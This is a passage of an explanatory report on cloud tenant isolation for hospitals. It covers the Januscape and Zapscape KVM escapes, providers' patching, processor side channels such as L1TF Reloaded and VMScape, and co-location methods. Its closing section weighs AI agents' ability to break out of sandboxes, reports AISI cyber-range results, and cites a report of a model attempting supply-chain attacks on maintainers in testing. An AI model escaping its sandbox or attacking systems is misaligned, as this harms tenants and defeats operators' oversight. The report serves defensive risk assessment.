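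There is still good reason to believe Kim. Kim used the flaw as part of kvmCTF, a Google programme in which researchers book time on a VM in a laboratory and try to attack the machine it runs on. SecurityWeek's *Google Offering $250,000 for Full VM Escape* reports that the programme requires previously unreported flaws and offers up to $250,000 for a full escape. VirtFusion reports that Januscape earned that top reward, and Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) also reports the payment. Google had good reason to check the escape before paying. But the escape was from a laboratory machine, and an attacker might have had to adapt the method considerably for a production host.

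The crash alone could disrupt a hospital. OVHcloud, a large French provider, tested the published code on one of its unpatched hosts, which crashed in about two minutes. OVHcloud estimated that a crash of one of its cheaper, densely packed hosts would abruptly restart several hundred customers' VMs. A hospital with a spare VM on another host could keep working, but an attacker could rent more VMs and repeat the attack elsewhere.

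### Which clouds were exposed

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) include a notice of 6 July, the day the Januscape flaw became public, which says that any x86 VM on an Intel server supporting nested virtualisation was potentially exposed, even if the VM did not use the feature. A hospital that did not use nested virtualisation could therefore have been at risk because another tenant on the same host was allowed to use it. Google patched the running kernels on its hosts without a restart and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers. The notice describes the patching both as under way and as in place worldwide, so it is unclear whether every host had the fix that day.

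OVHcloud, which had about a million VMs on tens of thousands of KVM hosts, received an alert on the afternoon of 7 July, a day after disclosure (Levrard, 2026, *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*). Its engineers had a repaired kernel that evening and began restarting hosts in Sydney the next morning, but the last machine did not have the fix until day eleven.

OVHcloud considered quicker or less disruptive alternatives to restarting its hosts. Live patching would have required it to loosen a kernel setting that helps it detect intrusions. It ruled out disabling nested virtualisation because it could not tell which customers relied on the feature and needed it to move running VMs between hosts. Moving every VM to a repaired host would have avoided interrupting customers but taken months. OVHcloud therefore restarted the hosts without waiting for customers' consent, but tried to avoid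 simultaneously restarting two hosts that served the same customer project.

The work itself caused some harm. On the first night, 20 to 30 of about 6,000 hosts failed to restart without help. Forced restarts probably interrupted disk writes and corrupted data on several VMs, and the Paris control plane returned errors for about two hours. Some customers learned of the work only when their machines went down. OVHcloud had also limited its warnings because it feared wider publicity would encourage customers to try the published exploit. Any bank or hospital on those hosts suffered an interruption even though no attack had taken place.

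Smaller providers were at risk too. ServerPoint offered nested virtualisation to customers who needed it and treated the repair as urgent, according to its *Our ColossusCloud VPS platform is patched against Januscape*. VEXXHOST began checking which of its hosts exposed the feature and considered restricting it where customers did not need it.

Of the two largest providers, Azure was not exposed to Januscape because its VMs run on Microsoft's Hyper-V, which is separate from KVM. AWS's hypervisor draws on KVM, but AWS's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) covers only Amazon Linux, the operating system that AWS supplies to customers. It shows when customers running their own hypervisors could install a fix, but gives no evidence about whether the hosts behind EC2, AWS's VM rental service, were affected.

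### How long a host stayed exposed

How long a host waited for a patch after disclosure depended heavily on which version of Linux it ran. Linux developers had added the fix to the main kernel code in June, on the 19th according to SecurityWeek and the 16th according to VirtFusion. The fix reached the stable versions, from which distributions build their own kernels, on 4 July, two days before disclosure. Debian's *linux 6.12.95-1* (2026) shows that Debian's maintainers prepared a fixed kernel for their current release that same evening. Other users had to wait, according to the dates on the distributions' notices.

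| Distribution | Date of repaired kernel | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 | 9 July | 3 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 | 14 July | 8 |
| Debian 12 | 18 July | 12 |
| Amazon Linux 2023 | 20 to 24 July, depending on the kernel | 14 to 18 |
| Debian 11 | 26 July | 20 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | 12 August | 37 |

The Debian dates come from *CERTFR-2026-AVI-0929* (2026) and *CERTFR-2026-AVI-0957* (2026), two notices by CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team. Ubuntu's *USN-8630-1* (2026) gives the date of the new Ubuntu kernel, and a companion notice, *USN-8630-2*, lists Januscape among the flaws fixed. AWS listed two older Amazon Linux 2 kernels as still awaiting a fix.

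These figures are minimums, because a repaired kernel takes effect only when the host restarts. A provider that waited for Ubuntu's package and then restarted its fleet over eleven days, the time OVHcloud took, would have left its last host exposed for 48 days after a working crash exploit became public. The provider could have shortened this by building its own kernel, which OVHcloud did within hours, or by turning off nested virtualisation. Arnold explained how to turn the feature off until updates were ready but warned that this might disrupt legitimate work. Operators also had to stop every VM on a host to do it.

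The repair was visible in Linux's public code for more than two weeks before Kim's announcement, and a skilled attacker who read it might have worked out which flaw it fixed. Agents that can study every kernel change would make this delay more dangerous.

The table shows a drawback to hospitals running their own hypervisors. In July, a hospital that relied on Ubuntu packages would have waited much longer for a patch than an OVHcloud customer. But it would not have shared its hosts with strangers, so an attacker would first have had to take over one of the hospital's own VMs, perhaps through a compromised agent the hospital had installed there.

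### Zapscape and a second round of patches

In August, operators who had just patched Januscape had to patch again for Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), another use-after-free in KVM's shadow tables. KVM checked that a table was still valid and then cleared out old pages, which could invalidate the table it had just checked. With the fix, KVM clears the pages before it checks the table.

The attacker again needed control of the guest's kernel and access to nested virtualisation. On Intel hosts, but not AMD hosts, the guest also needed access to two particular formats of memory table. The flaw affected Linux from version 5.9 onwards and was fixed in releases including 6.12.101 and 7.1.6.

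Kim's public demonstration was more serious this time, because it ran a command on the host and left a file owned by the host's administrator. It worked on an AMD system running Linux 7.1.3. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) lists 7.1.3 among the releases that fixed Januscape, so an operator who had updated promptly in July was still vulnerable to the next flaw. Kim cautioned that an attacker would have to adapt the code to the host's configuration before it would work against a cloud. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* mentions only instability and denial of service, which are less serious than what Kim had shown, so a hospital that set its priorities by that description might have patched too slowly.

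The defenders did better with Zapscape. Kim reported it on 11 July, and developers merged a fix on 21 July. Linux distributions received five days' private warning before Kim published on 6 August. Debian released a patched kernel for its current version that day, as CERT-FR's *CERTFR-2026-AVI-1030* (2026) and Debian's *DSA-6415-1* show. On 7 August Google said it had already live-patched all its affected Intel and AMD hosts and had seen no exploitation.

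Two serious flaws in the same part of KVM within five weeks suggest that more may remain there. Levrard expects OVHcloud to need its emergency procedure again within months. The rest of the hypervisor may have a lower error rate, because Kim was searching an unusually complicated part of it. Many customers never need that part, and a provider that disables nesting where it can keeps most attackers from reaching it.

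### Other hypervisors and shared graphics processors

Google's cloud also uses VMware's ESXi hypervisor, which Google VMware Engine runs for customers who want to keep using VMware's software. In late July Google warned those customers about CVE-2026-47876 and four other flaws in ESXi and the VMware management software vCenter, and rated the group critical. There was no workaround, and the fix was an upgrade to version 8.0 U3k. Google was still applying patches from Broadcom, VMware's owner, on 31 July, and it advised customers to watch for unusual activity in the meantime. Google's notices do not give separate conditions for each flaw, so they do not show what an attacker needed to exploit CVE-2026-47876. They do show that Google is slower to fix a product when it depends on another company's patches than it is to fix KVM, whose code it can change itself.

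Cloud Hypervisor, an open-source program for running lightweight VMs, had a narrower flaw, CVE-2026-27211. It let a guest read host files that the hypervisor's own process could read, but not run code on the host. The attacker needed write access to the VM's disk image, so hosts that used only trusted, read-only images were unaffected. The developers fixed the flaw in version 50.1. Cloud Hypervisor is written in Rust, which is designed to prevent errors such as use-after-free, but this flaw was a mistake in how the program interpreted a disk, which no programming language rules out.

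The 2025 flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, broke a different boundary, the one between a container and the machine it runs on. The toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors, and many AI services depend on it. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone who could run their own container image on a machine with the toolkit could take control of the whole machine. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. If a provider had run several customers' containers on one machine without further isolation, one customer could have reached the others' data and models. If each customer had a separate VM, the attacker would have gained control of only their own VM.

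Google's bulletins support the usual advice not to rely on containers alone. Between mid-March and mid-May 2026, Google published more than a dozen notices about Linux kernel flaws that could let a program gain extra privileges on machines that run containers. At least two of these flaws allowed a container escape. In June it reported a group of flaws in containerd, the software that starts and manages containers, that could let somebody with permission to create containers take over the host. Its two notices about escapes from KVM followed in July and August. These counts are not a fair measure of risk, because many more people search the general kernel for flaws and a single KVM escape can endanger many customers. But a customer who relies on containers alone has to patch far more often.

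### Has anyone escaped in a real cloud?

Outside research, there appears to be no publicly confirmed escape from one customer's VM to another's on AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. These providers have rented VMs to strangers for well over a decade, including to criminals with a strong motive to break out. That is substantial evidence that escapes have been rare, or at least that attackers have found them less useful than other methods.

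Attackers use guest-to-host escapes outside the large clouds. In March 2025 Broadcom patched a set of ESXi flaws and said it had information suggesting that someone had already exploited them. Many organisations run ESXi in their own data centres, where an intruder who controls one VM may want to reach the rest of the company. A lack of interest in escapes therefore cannot explain the large clouds' good record.

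Part of the explanation may be economic. An attacker who finds a reliable KVM escape can legally collect $250,000 from Google. Someone who wants a particular hospital's data cannot normally choose to share its host, and a stolen password is a cheaper and more direct way in. This protection would weaken if AI made escapes much cheaper to find.

The absence of public reports of such attacks is also weaker evidence of isolation than it seems. An attacker who takes over a host may be able to alter its logs, and a hospital sharing that host cannot inspect it. Only the provider could notice the attack, and it may prefer to tell affected customers privately. A clumsy attack would probably crash hosts and attract attention, so the absence of reports is better evidence against frequent or careless attacks than against a few quiet ones.

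Customers' data can also cross between tenants with the hypervisor intact. Google disclosed at least four such flaws in 2026:

- In Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for machine-learning projects, predictable storage names could have let an attacker without an account run code in another customer's environment and steal models.
- A function in App Engine, a service for running web applications, leaked other customers' request logs.
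- Firebase Studio, a programming tool, allowed signed-in users to download other customers' source code.
- A missing permission check shared by BigQuery, Dataform and Colab Enterprise could have let a signed-in attacker take over another customer's code repository.

Google fixed or mitigated all four itself. In each case, a check on names or permissions failed in a service that many customers share, and neither a stronger hypervisor nor a private host would have helped. An agent looking for the easiest way to reach another tenant might well start with such checks.

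### The providers' reply

Large providers can answer that a flaw in public KVM code is weak evidence about their own systems, because they modify their hypervisors, disable features they do not need and often receive warnings before the public does. AWS's record gives this some support. In autumn 2014, a flaw in Xen, the hypervisor AWS then used, forced it to restart customers' machines. The company had evidently improved by March 2015, when it repaired its hosts against other Xen flaws before their details became public. The Register (2015) reported that AWS could update over 99.9 per cent of its VMs without a restart, and that fewer than 10 per cent had been affected. In May 2015 AWS said that Venom did not affect its cloud, according to Fortune's *Amazon says its cloud not bitten by Venom flaw* (2015).

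Google's handling of Zapscape is the best recent example, since the company had patched its hosts by the day after disclosure. Google also runs kvmCTF, which encourages researchers to report flaws to the company before telling anyone else.

Januscape gives this argument less support. Google's modifications did not remove the flaw, and Google says its production hosts were potentially exposed. Levrard mentions no advance warning to OVHcloud, which had also modified its kernels. Early warning also helps only when whoever finds a flaw reports it. An attacker who found Januscape in 2020, for example, would have had six years before any provider knew there was anything to patch. During that time, customers' safety depended on how few people had found the flaw and on whether their provider had disabled nesting for other reasons.

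On balance, the reply is convincing about patching speed but much less so about unknown flaws. A hospital on a large cloud is probably safer from a published escape than one on a small host that waits for its distribution to release patched packages. Whether it is also safer from an unpublished escape depends on how much of the vulnerable code its provider still runs, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

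Providers could easily produce better evidence. They could publish the date on which the last affected host received each repair, and the share of hosts that allowed nested virtualisation when the flaw became known. They could invite independent researchers to attack the hypervisor they actually use, on machines set aside for testing, since kvmCTF tests a laboratory system. After a flaw such as Januscape, they could search old crash records for signs of earlier attempts to exploit it, and have an outside auditor confirm the results. If several large providers did this and found nothing, the ordinary-tenant view would have much better support than the absence of public scandals. A single confirmed case of one customer reaching another would strengthen the argument for giving hospitals and banks their own hosts, especially if the provider had patched on time.

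## Whether one tenant can read another's data through the processor

A side channel can leak data through the hardware that tenants share without breaking through the hypervisor, as a guest-to-host escape does. A provider could therefore fix every known escape and still expose a hospital's encryption keys to another VM on the same server. Researchers and cloud companies have argued for years about whether such leaks could happen in a working commercial cloud. Research published in 2024 and 2025 showed that they could happen in Google's cloud, although the attacks needed particular conditions.

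### How a processor leaks data

AWS explains side channels with a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. The program never shows the password, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so someone who times enough guesses can work out the password character by character.

Processors leak similar clues through their caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Fetching data from main memory takes dozens of times longer than fetching it from the nearest cache. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes the Intel chips behind most of Google's Cloud Run service. Each core, the part of the chip that runs programs, has its own inner caches. The smallest, called L1, holds 32 kilobytes of data. All the cores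 share a last-level cache of up to 38.5 megabytes.

A tenant cannot read a neighbour's data in the shared cache, but it can time access to its own. If some of its data has become slow to fetch, another program has probably pushed that data out of the cache, and the data's location there gives a clue to which memory addresses the other program used. If that program is cryptographic software that uses different addresses depending on the bits of its key, the clue can help reveal the key. Careful programmers avoid writing code like that. AWS has also proved mathematically that secrets have a negligible effect on the timing of its encryption library, s2n-tls.

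Speculative execution causes a more serious kind of leak. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them before confirming the prediction. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched may stay in a cache. This may include memory the program isn't allowed to read. An attacker who can influence the predictions may be able to make the processor fetch a secret, then infer it from timing. Researchers disclosed the first flaws of this sort, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018 and have found many related ones since.

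Chipmakers can design these flaws out of new processors. But cloud companies keep their machines for years, and on older chips they depend on software defences that block the known ways to exploit a flaw without removing its cause.

### A web server's key on Google Cloud

In *Rain*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested whether those software defences were good enough. The team, mostly from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, combined two weaknesses known since 2018 in an attack called L1TF Reloaded.

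L1 Terminal Fault, or L1TF, is a flaw in older Intel processors that can let a VM read whatever is in its core's L1 cache, even if the data belongs to someone else. Providers had tried to keep other customers' data out of reach by clearing that cache at certain moments and never running two customers' VMs on one core at the same time. The other weakness, a "half-Spectre gadget", is a common software pattern that can make a processor speculatively fetch the wrong data but gives an attacker no way to see it, so programmers mostly considered it harmless. The researchers found one in the KVM hypervisor that could load another tenant's data into the cache, where L1TF exposed it.

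The researchers rented whole hosts from Google and AWS with both companies' permission and put only their own VMs on them, so no real customer was at risk. They otherwise worked as ordinary customers, with no inside information about either company's hypervisor. Google and AWS confirmed that their sole-tenant hosts use the same hardware and software as their shared ones, so the results also apply to hosts with many customers. A real attacker would also need to get a VM onto the victim's host, which the experiment did not test.

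On Google Cloud, the researchers tried to steal the private key of a server in a separate VM running Nginx, a widely used web server program. They recovered the complete key in 25 of 28 attempts across six hosts, and the other three failed early. Successful attempts took 14.2 hours on average. The researchers then added three VMs that kept the host's memory, disks and network extremely busy, and sent the web server 100 requests a second. All ten attempts under this load succeeded, in an average of 15.2 hours. The paper's abstract rounds this to 15 hours, which is why published accounts of the attack give two different times.

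The time an attack took could differ greatly from the average, depending on luck. An initial search of the host's memory took up about three quarters of the time, and it could last half an hour or three days. Once the attack had found the web server, it needed only about 24 minutes to read the key.

Neither company's monitoring detected any of this, although the researchers worked on the two clouds for several months and Google had been monitoring for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the project, adds that the attack could reveal which other customers' VMs were on the host and what programs they were running.

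### Why the same attack failed on AWS

AWS's hypervisor contained the same KVM weakness. At about one byte per second, roughly 95% of the leaked bytes were correct on AWS, compared with 50% on Google Cloud, where a defence that Google has not made public introduced errors. But on AWS the attack reached only the host's own data, which showed that the two victim VMs existed but included nothing from inside them.

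The difference was which memory each hypervisor could reach. A hypervisor has a map of the memory it can use, and for convenience this map often includes the memory of every VM on the host. Speculative execution can make a hypervisor fetch only memory on this map. AWS leaves customers' memory off its hypervisor's map, so the attack could not make the hypervisor fetch a customer's key. AWS's rule against sharing cores would not have been enough by itself, since Google had a similar rule and the attacker's VM shared its core only with the hypervisor.

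Saidi says in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that the attack on AWS's Nitro system does not put the data inside customers' VMs at risk. The experiment supports this for the main memory of VMs and for the processor state that the hypervisor saves when a VM pauses. The researchers did not check whether customers' data might remain elsewhere, such as in input and output buffers. They also point out that even mundane facts about a host can help an attacker who has a second flaw to exploit, because many escapes from a VM depend on knowing where things are in memory.

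The team told Google and AWS about the attack in May 2025 and announced it publicly that August. Both companies have deployed a Linux patch that removes that gadget. On its vulnerable processors, Google also introduced address space isolation, which Linux Plumbers Conference's *Address Space Isolation* (2024) describes as dividing memory into sensitive and non-sensitive parts. The hypervisor normally uses a memory map that leaves out the sensitive part. It switches to the full map, and applies the slower protections, only when it has to. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given.

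Google's second measure, restricting the map, probably protects customers much more than the patch does, because it works even if other half-Spectre gadgets remain in KVM. In 2020 Google tried to remove every such gadget it could find, and it missed this one. Amazon engineers have proposed bringing a similar protection to the standard version of KVM, which smaller providers use. Kalyazin, Roy and colleagues say that removing a VM's memory from the host kernel's map makes that memory immune to a large class of these attacks, including some not yet discovered.

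A customer can reduce the risk from L1TF by choosing newer machines. Hertogh and colleagues found that four of AWS's 10 Intel-based types of general-purpose VM might run on affected chips, as might four of Google's 20. Neither company publishes how many machines it has for each type. Researchers also found comparable leaks in newer Intel processors in 2023 and newer AMD processors in 2025.

### VMScape

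In September 2025, a month after the Amsterdam team's announcement, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, which exploits the branch predictor, the part of a processor that predicts which way a program will go next. A VM's activity should not influence the predictions made for software on the host, but the researchers found gaps in that separation. On hosts that run KVM with QEMU, the program that imitates a VM's devices, a malicious VM could make QEMU fetch secrets from QEMU's own memory and could then infer them through a side channel.

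The abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* (2025) gives a leak rate of 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors with unmodified QEMU software. As an example, the researchers extracted a disk encryption key. The whole attack took 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, while SC Media reports less than 13 minutes. SC Media also reports 98.7% accuracy and a 43% success rate, so an attacker might have to try more than once.

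VMScape was much faster than L1TF Reloaded, but it is weaker evidence that one customer can read another's data. Each VM normally has its own QEMU process, and the flaw arises when the processor switches from a VM to the process that serves it. The secrets most directly at risk are therefore those that the provider holds for the attacker's own VM. Root (2025), in *Virtual-machine escape*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, says that stolen keys open a direct path to neighbouring VMs. That would be true if QEMU's memory held a credential that worked for several customers, such as one for a shared storage system, but a well-designed cloud would not put one there.

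The Zurich researchers found the weakness in AMD's Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors and in Intel's Coffee Lake chips, which date from 2017. Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists more Intel chips, including Cascade Lake, which is common in servers, and most generations from Alder Lake onwards. Root says newer Intel designs make the current version of the attack impossible. These accounts are compatible, because the researchers warned that related gaps might affect recent Intel chips even where their demonstration would not work. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing protections can deal with the problem.

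Linux now clears the branch predictor after a potentially malicious VM has run and before QEMU resumes. Processors that run two threads on each core may need a further setting for complete protection. The Zurich researchers found that clearing the predictor selectively, as this fix does, has minimal effect on performance in common scenarios. According to the kernel developers' note in OSV's *CVE-2025-40300*, the slowdown mainly affects workloads that switch often between the hypervisor and programs such as QEMU. A hospital database that constantly reads and writes to disk might therefore slow down more than most software. The major Linux distributions have released the update.

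### What a slow leak can steal

At 32 bytes per second, an attacker would obtain about 2.8 megabytes a day. At the one byte per second of L1TF Reloaded, the attacker would obtain 86 kilobytes a day, less than a typical photograph. The table shows how long some thefts would take at each speed, assuming that the attacker makes no errors and already knows where to look, and that a patient's record is 10 kilobytes of plain text.

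| What the attacker wants | Size | At 1 byte per second | At 32 bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web server's 2,048-bit key | 256 bytes | About 4 minutes | 8 seconds |
| One patient's record | 10 kilobytes | Nearly 3 hours | About 5 minutes |
| Any gigabyte of data | 1 gigabyte | Nearly 32 years | About a year |
| The records of 500,000 patients | 5 gigabytes | About 158 years | About 5 years |

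The obvious target of such an attack is a key or password, because it is tiny and may give access to much more. Nobody would copy a hospital's database this way, but a determined attacker might want the record of one politician or celebrity, and could get it in an afternoon.

What an attacker can do with a stolen key depends on the type of key. With the private key of a hospital's web server, an attacker can impersonate the hospital's patient portal. The attacker would also need to divert people to the false site, perhaps by tampering with a network, but browsers would show no warning, so people would type in their passwords as usual. The key would not normally decrypt traffic that the attacker had recorded earlier, because modern encrypted connections use temporary keys that both sides then discard. A disk-encryption key lets an attacker read everything on the disk, but only if the attacker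 also has a copy of the disk.

A stolen cloud credential could do the most damage. A long-lived AWS secret key is 40 characters, so an attacker could read one in little more than a second at VMScape's speed. If that key gives access to the patient database, the attacker could then log in over the internet and download a gigabyte of records in minutes, instead of taking a year to leak it through the processor.

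Hospitals can limit this risk without changing where their VMs run. They can use temporary credentials, which expire, often within hours. An attacker would then have to steal new ones, though by then the attacker would know where to find them. Hospitals can also keep their most important keys in a separate security device that signs data on request and never releases the keys into a VM's memory. They can also restrict credentials to work only from their own networks.

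### Getting onto the victim's host

These attacks require the attacker to share a physical machine with the victim, and customers do not choose which machine they get. If a hospital's VM were on one of 10,000 identical hosts and the provider placed new VMs at random, an attacker would have to start about 7,000 VMs for a 50% chance of getting one onto the same host.

However, placement is not random. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud!* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) showed that an attacker could estimate where a chosen VM was within Amazon's EC2 service, then start new VMs until one shared its host. The paper also explored how the attacker could then extract information through side channels. In a bulletin reproduced by Purdue University, Amazon acknowledged that such methods could increase an attacker's chance of sharing a server with a particular target.

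Clouds have since become far larger, and most now put customers in private virtual networks that hide the clues an attacker might once have used. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) say in *Everywhere All at Once* that these changes make it especially hard to reach the victim's host. They still reached it on Cloud Run, a serverless platform, meaning that the provider chooses the machines and starts or stops copies of a customer's program according to demand.

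In *Bit of a Close Talker*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Shao, Nazari and colleagues looked for a method that would work on different serverless clouds. The scheduler, the software that places programs on hosts, tends to follow regular patterns, such as choosing a host that already stores the packages a program needs. The researchers found that an attacker could learn and exploit these patterns by using the service as an ordinary customer does. They hope their analysis will lead to schedulers that are harder to exploit.

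These results apply less directly to a hospital's records system, which would usually run for months in a full VM and rarely start new copies. They are more relevant to smaller services that a hospital might run on a serverless platform, such as appointment booking. Agent sandboxes start and stop constantly, as those services do, so a provider might well put both on the same hosts, away from large databases. These studies cover only ordinary processors. Leaks between tenants through graphics processors would matter most to companies that run AI models on shared ones.

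An attacker who doesn't mind whose data they steal doesn't need to find a particular customer's host. On a vulnerable host, L1TF Reloaded could have let the attacker see what the neighbouring VMs were running and, if none looked interesting, rent a VM elsewhere. Data on how widely each customer's VMs are spread across hosts would help to measure this risk, but providers keep it private.

### Are these attacks practical outside a laboratory?

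Doubts about processor attacks are reasonable. VUSec acknowledges that these attacks require rare expertise, leak data slowly and unreliably, and work only against someone on the same machine. Root thinks a real VMScape attack on modern servers is unlikely, and notes that AMD's memory encryption for VMs, a form of confidential computing, adds further protection.

Several of the more technical objections have not held up well. L1TF Reloaded took about as long on a host under extreme load as on a mostly idle one, which undercuts the objection that a busy commercial host would be too noisy. Nor did the attack require extensive prior knowledge of the provider's private software, as another objection held. The Amsterdam team knew neither the version nor the settings of Google's hypervisor and worked out what it needed from the leaked data.

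According to Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, AWS's published security design dismissed attacks through the last-level cache as impractical. A program may stay on a serverless host for only a few minutes, and the best existing methods would have needed at least 14.6 hours to prepare an attack on the live Cloud Run service. The researchers reduced the preparation to 2.4 minutes. Once on the victim's host, they could complete the whole attack in about 19 seconds if they knew roughly where in the cache to look.

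The researchers attacked a program that signs data using ECDSA, a common method that needs a new secret number for each signature. They recovered a median of 81% of the bits of that number. Someone who learns enough bits from enough signatures can calculate the private key. The researchers deliberately chose signing software with a known weakness, and well-written cryptographic code would have been much safer. But the leak came from the hardware, and they believe the same techniques might work on AWS and Azure.

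AWS customers worried about this cache can avoid sharing it without renting a whole host. On a typical Intel machine with two processors, a VM half the largest available size has one processor's cache to itself, which customers can check from inside the VM. The cheapest "burstable" VMs can also share a core by running on it at different times, and AWS clears the traces of one customer's work before the next customer's begins.

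*From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison et al., 2025) reports that cloud companies remain sceptical. They can fairly say that nobody has caught a criminal attacking their customers this way. However, Google's and AWS's monitoring missed months of experiments on machines where both companies knew the researchers were working. The lack of detected attacks is therefore weaker evidence that none have happened than it is for guest-to-host escapes, where a careless attacker is likely to crash the host.

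Calling these attacks "impractical" is best understood as a judgment about the money and effort they require. The evidence supports that judgment for an ordinary criminal who wants to make money quickly. The judgment is much less convincing for an intelligence service that wants one particular key, can hire specialists and would prefer to leave no trace.

### What an agent's patience would change

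An AI agent's patience would help an attacker more in preparing L1TF Reloaded than in running it. The attack takes hours, but it is a program that a person can leave unattended. To prepare it, the researchers had to compare leaked data with their own copy of KVM to work out how Google and AWS had arranged their hypervisors' memory. They describe some of this as manual work that took considerable effort. If agents could do it reliably, an attacker would no longer need a team of specialists for each cloud, and small providers might lose the protection they get from running unusual software that takes too much work to attack.

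Agents could also search hypervisor code for more half-Spectre gadgets. Automated scanners may miss some, and many cannot tell which ones an attacker could exploit. An agent that could search tirelessly and judge this better would help both attackers and cloud providers. Providers have an advantage because they can search their own private code and fix what they find, while attackers have to work from the public version and guess how the private code differs.

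Persistence helps an attacker most when failed attempts have no consequences. Repeated password guesses usually trigger an alarm, but a failed attempt to read another tenant's memory may leave nothing for the provider to notice. An agent could then keep trying on one host after another until it ran out of money or time.

Limiting how long an agent session can run would help against the slower attacks. A session in AWS's AgentCore lasts at most eight hours, and L1TF Reloaded took almost twice that on average, although a lucky attempt could finish sooner. AWS's Instances option allows 14 days, which would be ample time for that attack. No practical limit would have stopped the attack on Cloud Run, which took 19 seconds.

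The sandbox may also hinder some attacks. L1TF Reloaded required administrator rights inside a VM and replaced the VM's kernel with a custom version. An agent confined by gVisor could not do that without first escaping from gVisor. However, SecurityWeek quotes VMScape's developers as saying that an ordinary user of a VM can carry out their attack, so removing an agent's administrator rights might not be enough to prevent it on an unpatched host.

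SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* reports the L1TF Reloaded researchers' view that these flaws are probably not much of a threat to regular users, but that cloud companies are different because their business is "to provide remote code execution as a service". That was already true when only people supplied the code. To gauge its exposure, a hospital should ask its provider whether the hypervisor can reach customers' memory, and on which generations of processor. On the machines that the Amsterdam team tested, this access determined whether the key leaked.

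## Whether agents are able and likely to break out

A cloud provider might reasonably prefer a very capable model that almost never tries to escape its sandbox over a weaker one that often tries. If a criminal directs the agent to escape, though, the agent needs no motive of its own, and the main limits are its ability and its readiness to refuse.

Ability is easier to measure than inclination, because testers can tell a model to attack something and see how far it gets. To measure inclination, they have to catch the model doing something nobody asked for, in a setting realistic enough for the result to hold outside the test.

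### Taking over a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, its main range imitated a small, weakly defended company, and AISI estimated that human experts would need 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, and that it did so in three of its 10 attempts.

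AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test of two OpenAI models. The new range, Zero Energy, had stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the security company SpecterOps helped to build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design. The range imitated a research company with separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and protective software on its machines. Each model started on a computer attached to the network, without a login for the company's Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research network with no help beyond being told that goal.

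GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and no person or AI system responded to the attacks. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines as AISI had intended. AISI had disabled a Windows password-protection feature that worked badly on the range's nested virtual machines. However, Zorz notes that AISI thought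 a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

Zero Energy did not test whether a model could cross from one cloud customer to another. Its simulated company ran everything on its own premises, with no cloud identity service, and the models did not need to escape from a hypervisor. The results are more relevant to a hospital that installs an agent on its own network and assumes that withholding passwords will contain it. A hospital with staff monitoring its systems would have had most of a day to notice the median attack. But at $168 a run, an attacker could afford to try hundreds of hospitals to find one without that monitoring.

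Over two weeks, AISI's staff and several advanced models also searched a staging copy of AISI's own cloud research platform for misconfigurations, and AISI says they found and fixed several real ones. An attacker's agent could look for the same kinds of mistake, although it would normally start with less access than AISI gave its models.

The results were less one-sided when Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking abilities, tested models on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% of each of these groups. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "elite" group. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so how difficult people find a challenge may be a poor guide to whether it will stop an agent.

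OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach it. A cloud provider that planned its defences around human attackers therefore has to expect tenants with this ability, whether or not any of them intends harm.

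### Getting out of a virtual machine

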